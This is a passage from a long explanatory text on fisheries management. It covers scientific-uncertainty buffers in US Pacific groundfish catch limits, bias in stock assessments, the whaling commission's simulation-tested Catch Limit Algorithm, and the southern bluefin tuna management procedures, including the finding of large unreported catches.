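A model's own margin of error is less reliable when data are poor. Scientists then have to fix more of the model's values by assumption, and the margin leaves out the uncertainty in those values, so it can be narrower for a stock that scientists know less about. Ralston and colleagues also could not measure sigma directly for most stocks, because the groundfish plan covered about 90 species and fewer than 30% of its listed stocks had ever been assessed.

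The scientific committee agreed that uncertainty could not be lower for a stock with poorer data, so it doubled the category 1 sigma of 0.36 to 0.72 for category 2 and quadrupled it to 1.44 for category 3. It chose those multiples by judgement rather than measurement. The council chose a P* of 0.45 for category 1 and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the others, which gave buffers of 4%, 17% and 31% for categories 1, 2 and 3. Category 3 now has a sigma of 2.0, still four times the category 1 value, and the same doubling puts category 2 at 1.0. These defaults are minimums, so the committee can use a higher sigma if an assessment supports one.

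Arrowtooth flounder, a category 2 stock in 2011, shows the effect of the annual increase. Its ABC was 83% of the OFL that year and 68% in 2025, and the default rules lower it to 65% for 2027 and 64% for 2028. If P* stayed at 0.40, the percentages for 2025, 2027 and 2028 imply sigmas of about 1.5, 1.7 and 1.75. The buffer grows until scientists assess the stock again, which gives the fleet a reason to want a new assessment.

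A stock can also move into the bottom category because its assessment is old. Pacific sardine was among the data-rich stocks in the 2011 study. Its latest assessment, from 2025, estimated the biomass at 30,158 tonnes, and there was no new one for the 2026–27 season. The scientific committee kept the OFL at 4,645 tonnes but applied the category 3 sigma of 2.0, partly because sardines have a short generation time (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2026). At P* = 0.40, that sigma would reduce the ABC to about 2,800 tonnes.

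A larger buffer does not always reduce the catch. For Pacific cod, which has an OFL of 3,200 tonnes, the ABC has fallen from 69% of the OFL in 2011 to 60% now. The ACL is still 50% of the OFL, as it was in 2011, because the council had already set it below the ABC for other reasons.

### Easing a cut

New assessments can change the OFL by much more than the buffer. Between 2025 and 2027 the OFL for sablefish fell from 39,085 to 14,935 tonnes, and the OFLs for widow rockfish and English sole fell by 60% or more. These falls may reflect both a real decline in the stock and a correction of earlier estimates. The sablefish buffer for 2025 was 6.5%, so if much of the fall was a correction, the buffer covered only a small part of that correction.

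Councils can spread a large cut over several years. The ACL for yellowtail rockfish north of latitude 40°10′ was 6,241 tonnes in 2025, and the default rules for 2027 gave an OFL of 5,051 tonnes and an ABC of 4,723 tonnes. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* lists a phased-in ACL of 5,050 tonnes for 2027 and 4,730 tonnes for 2028. The 2027 limit is one tonne below the OFL, which leaves practically no buffer for scientific uncertainty.

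Phasing in a cut protects incomes, as the 10% brake on Northeast Arctic cod does, but it removes the buffer just when a new assessment has lowered the estimate. American law still caps the catch limit at the OFL. Because the 2025 limit for yellowtail was above the new OFL, the council could not have kept it, as Canada's minister nearly did for northern cod in 1989.

### Buffers and biomass triggers

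A buffer reduces the catch to allow for error in the estimate, while a biomass trigger, such as the bend in the hockey-stick rule, reduces it when the estimate is low. The Pacific council uses both. Its "40-10" adjustment lowers the ACL below the ABC once a stock falls under 40% of its unfished spawning level, and cuts it to zero at 10%. For canary rockfish in 2027, the buffer took 51 tonnes off the OFL, and the 40-10 adjustment would have taken off another 37. The council dropped the adjustment for this stock and set the ACL at the full ABC of 643 tonnes.

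For badly depleted stocks, the rebuilding rules reduce the catch limit much more than the buffer does. In 2011 the ABC for canary rockfish was 96% of the OFL, but the ACL was 17% because the stock was under a rebuilding plan. For widow rockfish the ACL was 12% of the OFL. The council did not intend the 4% buffers to produce cuts that large.

*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* simulated more than 80 control rules at several levels of scientific uncertainty to test how well the two tools help over-exploited stocks recover. Both tools reduced the catch, and the amount lost for a given reduction in risk depended on the species, the level of uncertainty and the details of the rule. Some combinations of a trigger, a limit and a buffer lost less catch than others for the same reduction in risk. These results support using the two tools together, but they do not identify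 a P* or a trigger that would suit every stock.

Neither tool does much about a single large overestimate. In the worked example from the first section, the sea held 35,000 tonnes of fish and the assessment gave 50,000. A buffer for σ = 0.5 and P* = 0.45 would have lowered the catch from 9,100 to about 8,550 tonnes and F from 0.30 to 0.28, still far above the 0.15 that the rule allows for a stock of 35,000 tonnes. The trigger would not have operated, because the estimate was above it.

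### When the errors lean one way

The formula assumes that assessments are too high as often as they are too low. Sigma cannot show whether this is true, because Ralston and colleagues measured the scatter of assessments around their average, and an error common to every assessment of a stock would not increase that scatter.

The strongest evidence that errors tend to be overestimates comes from the 230 stocks whose revisions Edgar and colleagues measured. On average, the 756 older biomass estimates were 9.8% higher than the latest ones. The older assessments overstated biomass as a fraction of its historical maximum for 66% of stocks and understated it for 33%.

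The error differed greatly between healthy and depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, the older estimates were about twice the latest ones for collapsed stocks (those below 10% of their maximum) and about 0.81 times the latest ones for stocks near their maximum. For overfished stocks, the overstatement was greatest in the final year of each assessment, and managers use that year's estimate to set catches. Bias was also larger in fast-warming waters and smaller where scientists had long series of data. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones. If the same errors persist, they estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 in the latest assessments.

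If assessments consistently overstate the OFL by a factor b, the true probability that the ABC is too high is Φ(z(P*) + ln(b)/σ) rather than P*, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table below applies this formula to a P* of 0.45 and a σ of 0.5, treating the OFL as proportional to biomass.

| Stocks | Older estimate ÷ latest estimate | Actual chance that the ABC is too high |
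|---|---|---|
| Near their maximum | 0.81 | 29% |
| Average of all 230 | 1.10 | 52% |
| Collapsed | 2.0 | 90% |

Widening sigma is a poor remedy. To bring the chance of overfishing a collapsed stock back down to 45%, the committee would have to halve the multiplier from 0.94 to 0.47. At P* = 0.45, that requires a sigma of about 6, three times the value for category 3. Correcting the estimate before applying the buffer would make more sense. Edgar and colleagues recommend that assessments of overfished stocks account for past revisions, since the same errors are likely to continue.

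Researchers still disagree about how common the bias is. *How consistent is the advice from stock assessments* (2022), a statistical analysis of stocks around the world, found little evidence of it. Estimates for the final year of an assessment were not consistently higher or lower than later estimates for the same year, though later assessments tended to move extreme values towards the average. Estimates of the OFL differed most between assessments. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 17% in Europe outside the EU and 107% for open-water stocks in the Pacific. These correspond to sigmas of about 0.17 and 0.87, which imply buffers of 2% and 10% at P* = 0.45. The paper suggests treating such figures as a minimum, because disagreement between assessments is only one source of error.

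The two findings may be partly compatible. An analysis that averages across all stocks can find little bias if overestimates of depleted stocks roughly cancel underestimates of healthy ones. Some of the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks could also come from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. They classified each stock by its latest assessment, and a stock whose latest estimate is too low is more likely to end up in the overfished group. Its older estimates then look too high, and the reverse happens in the healthy group. The results changed little when they used each stock's status five years earlier, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Sorting would not explain the average overstatement of 10% across all the stocks.

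In their commentary, Froese and Pauly side with Edgar and colleagues and argue that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover. Overestimates may do less harm than the table suggests, since fleets often catch less than their limit. Satterthwaite points out that estimated fishing mortality in recent years has often been well below F_MSY, and an ABC that is too high causes overfishing only if boats catch enough of it.

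Satterthwaite also shows how bias could arise even if every individual assessment were sound, because reviewers and council members may question a pessimistic assessment more closely than an optimistic one and send it back for another attempt. When scientists criticised this extra scrutiny at the Pacific council in 2021, a voting member replied that it was logical to give pessimistic assessments more attention because managers and fishers need confidence in them.

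He tested the effect on two million simulated stocks with a sigma of 0.5 and no initial bias. Redoing assessments at random changed nothing, and redoing the least accurate ones, whether too high or too low, narrowed the errors without shifting them. When he redid only those that erred most on the pessimistic side, the resulting OFLs were too high overall, even though each new assessment was unbiased. Redoing about 10% of assessments was enough to cancel the buffer at P* = 0.45 if most of the error came from choices made in a particular assessment, and about 20% if half of it did. The simulation assumed that reviewers could identify the worst errors, which real reviewers can do only imperfectly, and he did not measure how often councils send assessments back.

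He recommends that councils settle the data and the standards for review before anyone knows the result, and that they use a larger buffer than the nominal P* implies. Some councils already restrict second attempts. The Mid-Atlantic council's scientific committee, for example, will reconsider a recommendation only if new data appear or someone finds an error in the assessment.

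## Whaling: a catch rule tested on simulated populations

The American buffer allows for random error in stock estimates, but it gives little protection when most of the estimates are too high. In the late 1980s scientists at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments created in 1946 to regulate whaling, set out to design a rule that would be safe even with biased surveys, false catch records and a wrong model of the population. They could not experiment on real whales, so they simulated a century of whaling under each candidate rule and kept the one that performed best.

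### The rule of 1975

In 1975, according to Gambell, the IWC adopted a "new management procedure" for commercial whaling. It compared each stock with the size that would produce MSY, which scientists usually put at 60% of carrying capacity, the number of whales an area can support without whaling. The procedure banned catches from any stock more than 10% below its MSY size, which meant below 54% of carrying capacity.

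To apply the rule, scientists needed to know each stock's present size, its size before whaling and the yield it could sustain. These are very hard to estimate because whales breed so slowly. A population growing at 1% a year gains about a tenth in a decade, and two surveys that each have a 20% margin of error cannot reliably detect that change. Kirkwood and Smith's *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies* describes how the IWC's scientific committee worked in those years. The committee fitted all the available data to get a best estimate of each stock, much as fisheries scientists did, and set catches that would keep the stock at or above the MSY level or move it there. Members interpreted the data differently and struggled to agree on each stock's status, which determined whether whalers could take any whales from it.

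In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Kirkwood and Smith list the scientists' failure to reach consensus among the major reasons for the vote. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* adds that member governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable.

### Choosing among five candidates

After the vote, the scientific committee began work on a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. The Commission first agreed on three objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock below 54% of carrying capacity, and the highest continuing yield. The second objective had the highest priority, and a procedure had to satisfy it before its designers could try to raise the catch.

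Several scientists developed competing procedures, and five remained when the committee made its choice in 1991. Kirkwood and Smith report that all five performed satisfactorily in simulation and that Justin Cooke's was the best. The committee judged each procedure by its results for the simulated whales and catches, so a more realistic population model helped only if it improved those results, and the winning procedure used a very simple model.

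### The Catch Limit Algorithm

Cooke's rule, the Catch Limit Algorithm, is the core of the Revised Management Procedure. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) gives its formulas and constants, following the IWC's specification. The algorithm uses the number of whales killed each year since whaling began and estimates of the total number of whales from sighting surveys, with their statistical errors. It does not use catch rates, which had misled the assessors of northern cod.

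A one-line model connects the two:

P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184 × μ × P(t) × [1 − (P(t)/P(0))²]

P(t) is the number of whales at the start of year t, C(t) is the catch in that year, and P(0) is the population before whaling. The last term is the stock's growth, which is zero when the stock is at its original size. The parameter μ measures productivity. Growth peaks when the stock is at 58% of its original size, where it equals about 0.95μ of the stock per year, so μ is roughly the fraction of the stock that whalers could take sustainably each year at that level.

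The calculation has three unknowns. It starts by giving equal weight to every value in a wide range for each:

- μ lies between 0 and 0.05.
- D, the present population as a fraction of P(0), lies between 0 and 1.
- b, the ratio of the survey estimate to the true number, lies between 0 and 1.67. A value of 1.5 means that surveys overstate the stock by half.

Any pair of values for μ and D, combined with the catch record, determines a complete history of the population. The algorithm compares that history, multiplied by b, with the survey estimates. It gives more weight to combinations of μ, D and b that fit the surveys better.

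This is ordinary Bayesian statistics except for one step. The algorithm raises the likelihood, which measures how well a combination fits the surveys, to the power 1/16. That has the same effect as quadrupling the margin of error of every survey, so it takes 16 surveys to supply the evidence that one would normally supply. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) explains that the purpose is to make the rule more robust, though a statistician who trusted the model would consider this a waste of data. The catch limit responds only weakly to each new survey, so one freak result will not make it jump the way the advice for northern cod did after the 1986 survey.

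For each combination, the algorithm then calculates a catch limit L:

- If D is 0.54 or less, L = 0.
- If D is above 0.54, L = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P(T), where P(T) is the present population.

For a stock of 20,000 whales at 70% of its original size, with μ = 0.02, this gives 3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 20,000 = 192 whales. The slope of 3 and the 0.54 threshold, called the protection level, are fixed. The threshold comes from the 1975 rule, and Kirkwood and Smith call it essentially arbitrary. They think such a high threshold would be much less suitable for many fish stocks than for whales.

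Each combination has its own L and its own weight, so the result is a spread of possible limits. The actual catch limit is the value with 41.02% of the weight below it. Greater uncertainty widens the spread and lowers this percentile, much as a larger sigma lowers the catch in the American formula. If at least 41.02% of the weight falls on populations at or below the protection level, the limit is zero.

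The last condition determines the catch limit for a stock that nobody has surveyed. With no surveys to change the weights, D is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so 54% of the weight lies at or below the protection level and the catch limit is zero. Whalers can hunt only after somebody has paid for surveys that make a healthy stock appear more likely. The incentive to survey continues once whaling starts. Butterworth (2008), in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*, notes that more frequent or more intensive surveys lead to larger limits under the procedure, and that limits shrink step by step if too many years pass without a new survey.

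### Where the 41st percentile comes from

Scientists chose the percentile by trial and error, although it looks like a statement about acceptable risk. They simulated an almost untouched stock that could sustain a yield of only 1% a year, applied the algorithm for 100 years, and adjusted the percentile until the median population ended at a chosen target, usually 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity. Aldrin and colleagues also ran the simulations for 300 years.

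| Percentile | Median stock after 100 years | Median stock after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4015 | 72% | 78% |
| 0.4629 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.5222 | 60% | 72% |

*Stock as a percentage of carrying capacity. The 300-year runs assumed a somewhat more productive population, so the columns are not strictly comparable.*

The documented value of 0.4102 is therefore close to the most cautious of the usual settings. The choice matters less in the long run, because the percentiles of the possible limits move closer together as surveys accumulate. Aldrin and colleagues found that even a percentile of 0.80 left the median stock at 70% of carrying capacity after 300 years.

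The stock then settles where the catch equals its growth. In the algorithm's own model, that happens when 3μ(D − 0.54) = 1.4184μ(1 − D²). The productivity μ cancels, which leaves D, the stock as a fraction of carrying capacity, at about 0.75. The 1975 rule failed partly because nobody could measure productivity. Under Cooke's rule, slow-growing and fast-growing stocks would end up at about the same fraction of carrying capacity, although the slow ones would take centuries to get there and yield far fewer whales. This holds only if real populations grow roughly as the model assumes.

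### Testing a rule in simulation

Fisheries scientists call this kind of testing management strategy evaluation. It requires an operating model, a simulated population that stands in for the real one and whose true size the tester always knows. The operating model is normally far more complex than the model inside the rule. For the whales, it tracked age and sex, while the algorithm tracked only a total. Each simulated year has five steps:

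1. The operating model gives the true number of whales.
2. The computer generates a survey estimate from that number, with whatever error and bias the tester has chosen.
3. The rule calculates a catch limit from the survey estimates and the reported catches alone.
4. The computer removes that number of whales from the true population.
5. The survivors age and breed, and the next year begins.

In this loop, the rule's mistakes affect later years. If it allows too large a catch, the simulated population falls, later surveys show the decline, and the tester can see whether the rule corrects the mistake in time. Checking the rule against past data would not show this, because past catches did not depend on the rule.

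Each run in the IWC's trials lasted 100 years, and the scientists repeated every scenario at least 100 times with different random survey errors. They recorded the total catch, its variation from year to year, and the lowest population in each run. To see how often the rule mistakenly allowed whaling, they also recorded the lowest population at which it still set a catch, and how much longer a depleted stock took to recover than it would have with no catch.

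A few mild "base case" trials assumed unbiased surveys and conventional population growth. Kirkwood and Smith reported that the candidates did relatively well on these and differed much more in the "robustness" trials, where something was badly wrong with the data or the population. In 2006, Aldrin and colleagues reran many trials of both kinds with five versions of the algorithm. The loosest version had a slope of 9.3 instead of 3. They thought it might drive the stock too low in several trials, and those trials show which errors are most dangerous.

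| Error or shock in the simulation | Did the loosest version drive the stock too low? |
|---|---|
| Surveys overstate the stock by 50% | Yes, for stocks starting at 30%, 60% and 99% of carrying capacity |
| Surveys understate the stock by 50% | No |
| Whalers reported only half of past catches | Yes, for a depleted, productive stock |
| Carrying capacity doubles over 100 years | Yes, for a depleted, productive stock |
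| Carrying capacity halves over 100 years | No |
| Surveys take place every 10 years instead of every five | No |
| A die-off halves the stock every 50 years on average | No |

Overestimates of the stock were the most consistent problem. The algorithm partly protects against them, because its range for b covers surveys that are up to 67% too high. Unreported catches are harder to allow for, because the algorithm treats the catch record as exact. If whalers killed twice as many whales as they reported, the original population was larger than the model estimates, and the stock looks less depleted than it is.

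The versions close to those in actual use performed better. When Norwegian scientists later tested a version with a slope of 4.7, no simulated stock went extinct in 300 years. Its weakest results were for stocks that started at 30% of carrying capacity, but 95% of those runs still ended the first century with at least 24% of carrying capacity, provided that surveys overstated the stock by no more than half and whalers reported at least half of their catches. Repeated die-offs brought some runs close to extinction under every version, even the most cautious, because stopping whaling after one die-off does not prevent the next.

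### Spreading the catch over areas

The calculation so far assumes that scientists know which whales belong to one stock, but often they do not. The whales on a feeding ground may come from one breeding population or several, and a catch limit that is safe for all of them together could wipe out a small population if whalers happen to hunt where it feeds.

The Revised Management Procedure deals with this by dividing an ocean region into Small Areas, each small enough that whalers are likely to take whales from each population present roughly in proportion to its size. It has two main ways to set catch limits for these areas.

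Under catch cascading, scientists calculate one limit for the whole region and share it among the Small Areas in proportion to the whales estimated in each. Under catch capping, they apply the algorithm separately to each Small Area and to the whole region. If the Small Area limits add up to more than the regional limit, scientists scale them all down to fit. In the example below, which uses invented figures, past whaling was concentrated in Area C, so its whales are estimated to be depleted and its separate limit is zero.

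| | Area A | Area B | Area C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated whales | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Regional limit | | | | 200 |
| Limits under cascading | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Separate limits | 150 | 90 | 0 | 240 |
| Limits under capping | 125 | 75 | 0 | 200 |

If all the whales belong to one population that mixes freely, cascading is safe and the zero limit in Area C only inconveniences the whalers there. If Area C has its own population, cascading lets whalers kill 20 whales a year, 1% of a stock that needs complete protection. Both methods allow 200 whales in total, but they differ in which mistake about population structure would do more harm.

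Before choosing a method for a particular region, the committee simulates the rival theories of how its whale stocks are distributed. For Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, the IWC's scientists considered one theory in which two stocks live in separate parts of the region and another in which the stocks mix where their ranges overlap. They ran variants of the procedure under both theories to find which variants were acceptable. The trials for North Atlantic minke whales in the IWC's *Report of the Scientific Committee, Annex D* (2021) divide that ocean into 11 sub-areas and assume that whales are spread evenly within each one, so the problem of uneven hunting remains at a smaller scale.

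### Designing for the worst case

Testing a rule against a list of possible errors depends on the testers writing a good list. Robust control, a method from engineering and economics, instead searches mathematically for the most damaging error of a given size. *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez, 2024) applies this method to a simple fish stock. The managers know that their model of how many young fish join the stock each year is only an approximation. An imaginary opponent, "malevolent nature", shifts those numbers in whatever way hurts the fishery most, within a limit on the total size of the shifts. The managers choose the rule that does best against this opponent, judged by how close biomass and F stay to their targets.

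Against such an opponent, managers have to assume that bad years follow one another more often than the data suggest. A depleted stock is then less likely to recover by itself, so it is better to cut fishing earlier and more sharply. Da-Rocha and colleagues find that a constant F is never robust, and that a robust rule has a steeper slope and a higher biomass limit than an ordinary one. With a further assumption about the range of normal variation, they derive a rule of thumb that cuts F by twice the percentage by which biomass falls short of its target and stops fishing at half of B_MSY. If biomass is 10% below target, F falls by 20%, compared with 10% under the gentler ICES slope.

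The whaling rule is stricter still. In its model, half of the MSY level is 29% of the original population, and the rule stops whaling at 54%. The two designs also guard against different errors. Da-Rocha and colleagues allow for unexpected changes in the number of young fish but assume that managers know the true biomass. For northern cod, the biomass estimate was wrong, and the IWC's trials covered that kind of error by simulating biased surveys.

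Worst-case design also requires judgement about what is plausible. Managers have to choose a limit on the opponent's shifts, and if that limit is high enough, the only safe rule is to stop fishing. Choosing the limit takes the same kind of judgement as choosing which scenarios to simulate.

### Which worlds to test

Kirkwood and Smith concede that testers can almost always find a hypothesis under which a given rule fails, so they must judge how credible each hypothesis is. They pass on a ranking of hypotheses by the support behind them, with data on the same species and region first, then data on a similar species or another region, then data on any species, and finally theory alone. The IWC linked its standards to such judgements. Butterworth describes a scheme under which a rule is allowed to leave a smaller population in a scenario that the committee considers less plausible.

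People with a stake in the catch can argue about these judgements. In South Africa, where scientists have used tested procedures for hake, sardine and anchovy since the early 1990s, Butterworth found that the fishing industry and conservation groups fought hardest over which operating models to include. The industry had a short-term interest in optimistic models, because they allow larger catches in the next few years. The dispute moves from the catch limit to the set of models, which can help because the parties settle it once for several years, before they know what the next survey will show.

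The list of tested scenarios may still leave out what actually happens. South African managers can override a procedure in "exceptional circumstances", when the stock has moved outside the range covered by the tests. Butterworth reports that this happened more often than the tests had predicted. This doesn't surprise him, because scientists base the scenarios on how the stock and similar stocks behaved in the past, and a stock may behave differently in future. Testing a wider range of scenarios would reduce these surprises but also lower the catch, and the industry would object that the extra margin was arbitrary. He prefers the narrower range, with annual checks and a fixed schedule of reviews, because a rule that the industry rejects won't protect the stock. That argument is strongest where managers can detect a surprise and recover from it.

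### Use since 1994

The Commission accepted the completed specification in IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), but it has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch. It first wanted an inspection and observation scheme to make sure whalers kept to the limits. Talks on the scheme began in 1994 and had reached an impasse by 2006. The scientists had removed one obstacle to a catch limit, but governments still disagreed about whether to hunt whales. They also disagreed about costs, the tracking of whale products and whether agreement on the scheme should end the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a package that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes and received 23, with 29 against.

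Norway objected to the moratorium and so is not bound by it. It uses the algorithm to set its own catch limits for minke whales in the north-east Atlantic. In 2006 it used a percentile of 0.5222, the least cautious of the three usual settings. Aldrin and colleagues, whose research the Norwegian government helped to fund, point out a flaw in any value above 0.5. Percentiles above the median rise as a distribution widens, so worse data could lead to a larger catch. They tested an alternative that fixed the percentile at 0.5 and raised the slope to 4.7. The results were similar, with slightly larger catches.

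Japan left the IWC in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month, calculating its catch limits with Norway's computer code and the same 60% target. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, lists the first limits.

| Species | Estimated whales | Annual limit | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sei | 34,718 | 174 | 0.5% |
| Bryde's | 34,473 | 187 | 0.5% |
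| Minke | 20,513 | 180 | 0.9% |

The team used the IWC's method but chose its own set of simulated populations, leaving out some of the population theories that the IWC's scientists had tested. It described these as closer to speculation than to hypotheses supported by data. Review panels later accepted lower limits. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan (2021), a panel accepted a limit of 167 minke whales in 2021, with two restrictions on where whalers could take them. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024) gives limits of 56 sei and 154 Bryde's whales. These figures assume that whales mix fully across Small Areas that extend beyond Japanese waters, but Japan's whalers take the whole catch within Japanese waters.

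The same approach has been in official use for longer in other hunts. Punt et al. (2014) note that the IWC uses simulation-tested procedures to set actual limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling, and that such testing spread more quickly through fisheries after a 1998 ICES symposium. The IWC also decided in advance that commercial whalers would bear any shortfall in a future commercial hunt. Under a 1998 IWC resolution, the calculated limit covers all whales that people kill, including those that die in fishing nets or ship collisions. Commercial whalers would get what remains after managers subtract those deaths and the aboriginal and scientific catches.

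## Southern bluefin tuna: agreeing on a rule when the stock size is disputed

The whaling commission tested its rule for years but never used it to set a commercial catch. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted the same approach and has set catch limits with it since 2012. Southern bluefin is a large, long-lived fish that ranges across the southern oceans and sells at high prices in Japan, mostly as sashimi. The CCSBT's members went for years without an agreed TAC because their scientists disagreed about the stock's prospects. They broke the deadlock by agreeing on a rule without first settling that dispute.

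### Same data, different forecasts

Commercial fishing for southern bluefin began in the 1950s. Australian boats caught young fish near the surface, and Japanese boats caught older ones with longlines. Australia, Japan and New Zealand introduced a TAC in 1985, roughly halved it for 1989, and formalized the arrangement through the CCSBT in 1993. From 1989 Japan's limit was 6,065 tonnes, Australia's 5,265 and New Zealand's 420.

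Every assessment in the late 1990s found that the stock was depleted. But the assessments differed widely on its chance of recovery at the catch levels of the time, according to Polacheck (2002, *Experimental catches and the precautionary approach*). One dispute concerned the catch rate of the Japanese longliners, the main index of the stock. The boats did not fish in the same places every year, so scientists had to guess how many tuna were in the waters the boats had left. If those waters held as many fish as the waters nearby, the stock was in better shape than if they were almost empty. The catch records could not settle which was true.

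Japan proposed a joint programme of extra fishing to resolve the disagreement about the stock. Australia and New Zealand rejected the plan, so in 1998 and 1999 Japan took extra catches on its own and called them experimental. The other two countries took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which ordered a halt to the experimental fishing. In 2000 an arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order. Polacheck, who worked for Australia's national research agency, argued that even a successful experiment would probably not have reconciled the forecasts. The members also had no agreed framework for turning the experiment's result into a quota.

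The CCSBT had no agreed TAC from 1998 to 2003. Apart from Japan's experimental catches, the three founders voluntarily kept to their old limits. Just Food, reporting on the failed talks of October 2001, put the breeding stock at about 40,000 tonnes, down from between 745,000 and 985,000 tonnes before commercial fishing.

### Agreeing on a rule

In its specification of the current rule, the CCSBT attributes the breakdown to uncertainty about the stock, conflicting views on how to resolve that uncertainty, competing assessment methods, and the lack of an agreed way to turn scientific advice into a TAC. Better data alone would not have removed all of these obstacles.

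In 2002 the members began to develop a management procedure, which fixes a harvest control rule along with the data and method of analysis it uses. Scientists built a set of simulated populations, or operating models, that covered the range of plausible views about the stock, from recovery to further decline. They no longer had to agree on which model was right, only on which rule did acceptably well across all of them.

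*Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes how scientists compared the candidate rules on total catch, risk of collapse and stability of catches. In 2005 the CCSBT adopted a rule that was a compromise between its more and less cautious members, but it never used the rule to set a total allowable catch.

### The unreported catches

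Some members had suspected cheating for years. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them Japanese, on a prime fishing ground that Japan had officially closed. The official figures did not show a problem. In ITLOS's *Matters for further elaboration by the Parties* (1999), a filing from the court case, Australia and New Zealand put Japan's catch in the mid-1990s at around 6,000 tonnes a year, close to its limit.

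Most southern bluefin ends up in Japan, where wholesale auctions keep sales statistics. In 2005 the Australian government compared these statistics with reported catches and found that the markets had sold far more tuna than the fleets had declared. Australia and Japan then agreed to an independent review, which reported in 2006.

Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, report that the review found about 178,000 tonnes of unreported catch between 1985 and 2005. From 1994 to 2005, the catch exceeded the members' agreed limits by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 tonnes a year, which is almost as much as the three founders' combined limit of 11,750 tonnes. The figures are rough because the same fish could pass through two markets, some sales bypassed the auctions, and frozen tuna could stay in storage for years.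 The panel could not agree on a single series of estimates and gave two. The market data did not identify the boats, but the scientific committee assumed that Japanese longliners had taken a significant part of the catch.

The 2005 rule relied on the catch rates in Japanese longliners' logbooks. If a boat caught three tuna and reported two, the true catch rate was 1.5 times the recorded one. Unreported catches exceeded 100% of Japan's reported catch overall and 200% in some years. The committee thought it most realistic that 25% to 75% of them came from the trips used to calculate the catch rates. On those figures, the true catch rate could have been 1.25 to 2.5 times the recorded one. The error also changed from year to year, which made the trend in catch rates unreliable.

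Polacheck and Davies also found that catch rates recorded by independent observers on board were no higher than those in the logbooks. The extra fish may therefore have come from trips outside the official season or area, with crews recording them as other species. If so, the catch-rate index would still be usable, but the catch history used to simulate every population would be wrong. The committee did not have the data to decide between these explanations, and Kurota and colleagues write that the work had to restart almost from the beginning.

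Meanwhile, the members returned to bargaining. In October 2005 they had failed to agree on a cut of about 30%, according to Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006). A year later, after the market review, they set a TAC of 11,810 tonnes for 2007–2009, about 3,100 tonnes lower than before. In 2009 they cut it by another 20%, to an average of 9,449 tonnes for 2010 and 2011.

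### The Bali Procedure

The CCSBT adopted its second rule, the Bali Procedure, in October 2011. It used two indices, the longline catch rate and an aerial survey that counted young fish. The main settings, listed in CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure*, were as follows:

- **Target:** a 70% probability of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original spawning biomass by 2035. Scientists adjusted the rule until it met this standard across the simulated populations.
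- **Period:** one TAC for each three-year block, calculated a year in advance after the first block.
- **Limits on change:** at least 100 tonnes and at most 3,000 tonnes, up or down.

The stock was then at about 5% of its original size. A hockey-stick rule with Australia's usual limit of 20% would have closed the fishery, whereas the Bali Procedure allowed fishing to continue and treated 20% as an interim target. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) presents the procedure as an alternative to closure and as the first fully tested rule for an international tuna stock.

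The limits on change steady incomes but slow cuts, as the 10% limit does for Northeast Arctic cod. Because the cap is in tonnes, it tightens as the TAC grows. The 3,000 tonnes allowed was 32% of the TAC in 2011 and would be 13% of the TAC for 2027–2029. If the stock started to decline in 2026, the rule would take account of that in 2028 at the earliest, and the lower TAC would apply from 2030. The TAC could fall by no more than 3,000 tonnes until 2033.

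### The Cape Town Procedure

In 2015 the members decided to end the aerial survey after its 2017 season. The Bali Procedure could not run without the survey, so in 2019 they adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which has three inputs. It keeps the three-year blocks, the limits on change and the old target, and adds a second target of a 50% probability of reaching 30% of the original spawning biomass by 2035.

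| Input | What it tracks | Effect on the TAC while the stock is rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Gene tagging, five-year average | Number of two-year-old fish | Cut below 1.0 million, small rise above 2.6 million |
| Longline catch rate, four-year average | Ages that longliners catch | Cut below an index of 0.45, rise above 1.42 |
| Close-kin genetics | Trend in breeding adults | Cut or rise, depending on whether adults are increasing fast enough |

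The two genetic inputs do not depend on logbooks. For gene tagging, scientists take a tiny tissue sample from live two-year-old tuna and release them. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the commercial catch and look for matching DNA. To estimate the size of the age group, they multiply the number tagged by the number sampled later and divide by the number of matches. In 2018 that gave 6,295 × 11,980 / 66, or 1.14 million fish.

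Close-kin genetics compares the DNA of adults landed in Indonesia with that of young fish landed in Australia. The fewer adults in the sea, the more likely a young fish's parent is to be in the sample. Half-siblings among the young fish also help estimate the number of adults and how fast they die.

The rule combines the inputs in one formula:

New TAC = old TAC × (1 + c + k) × g

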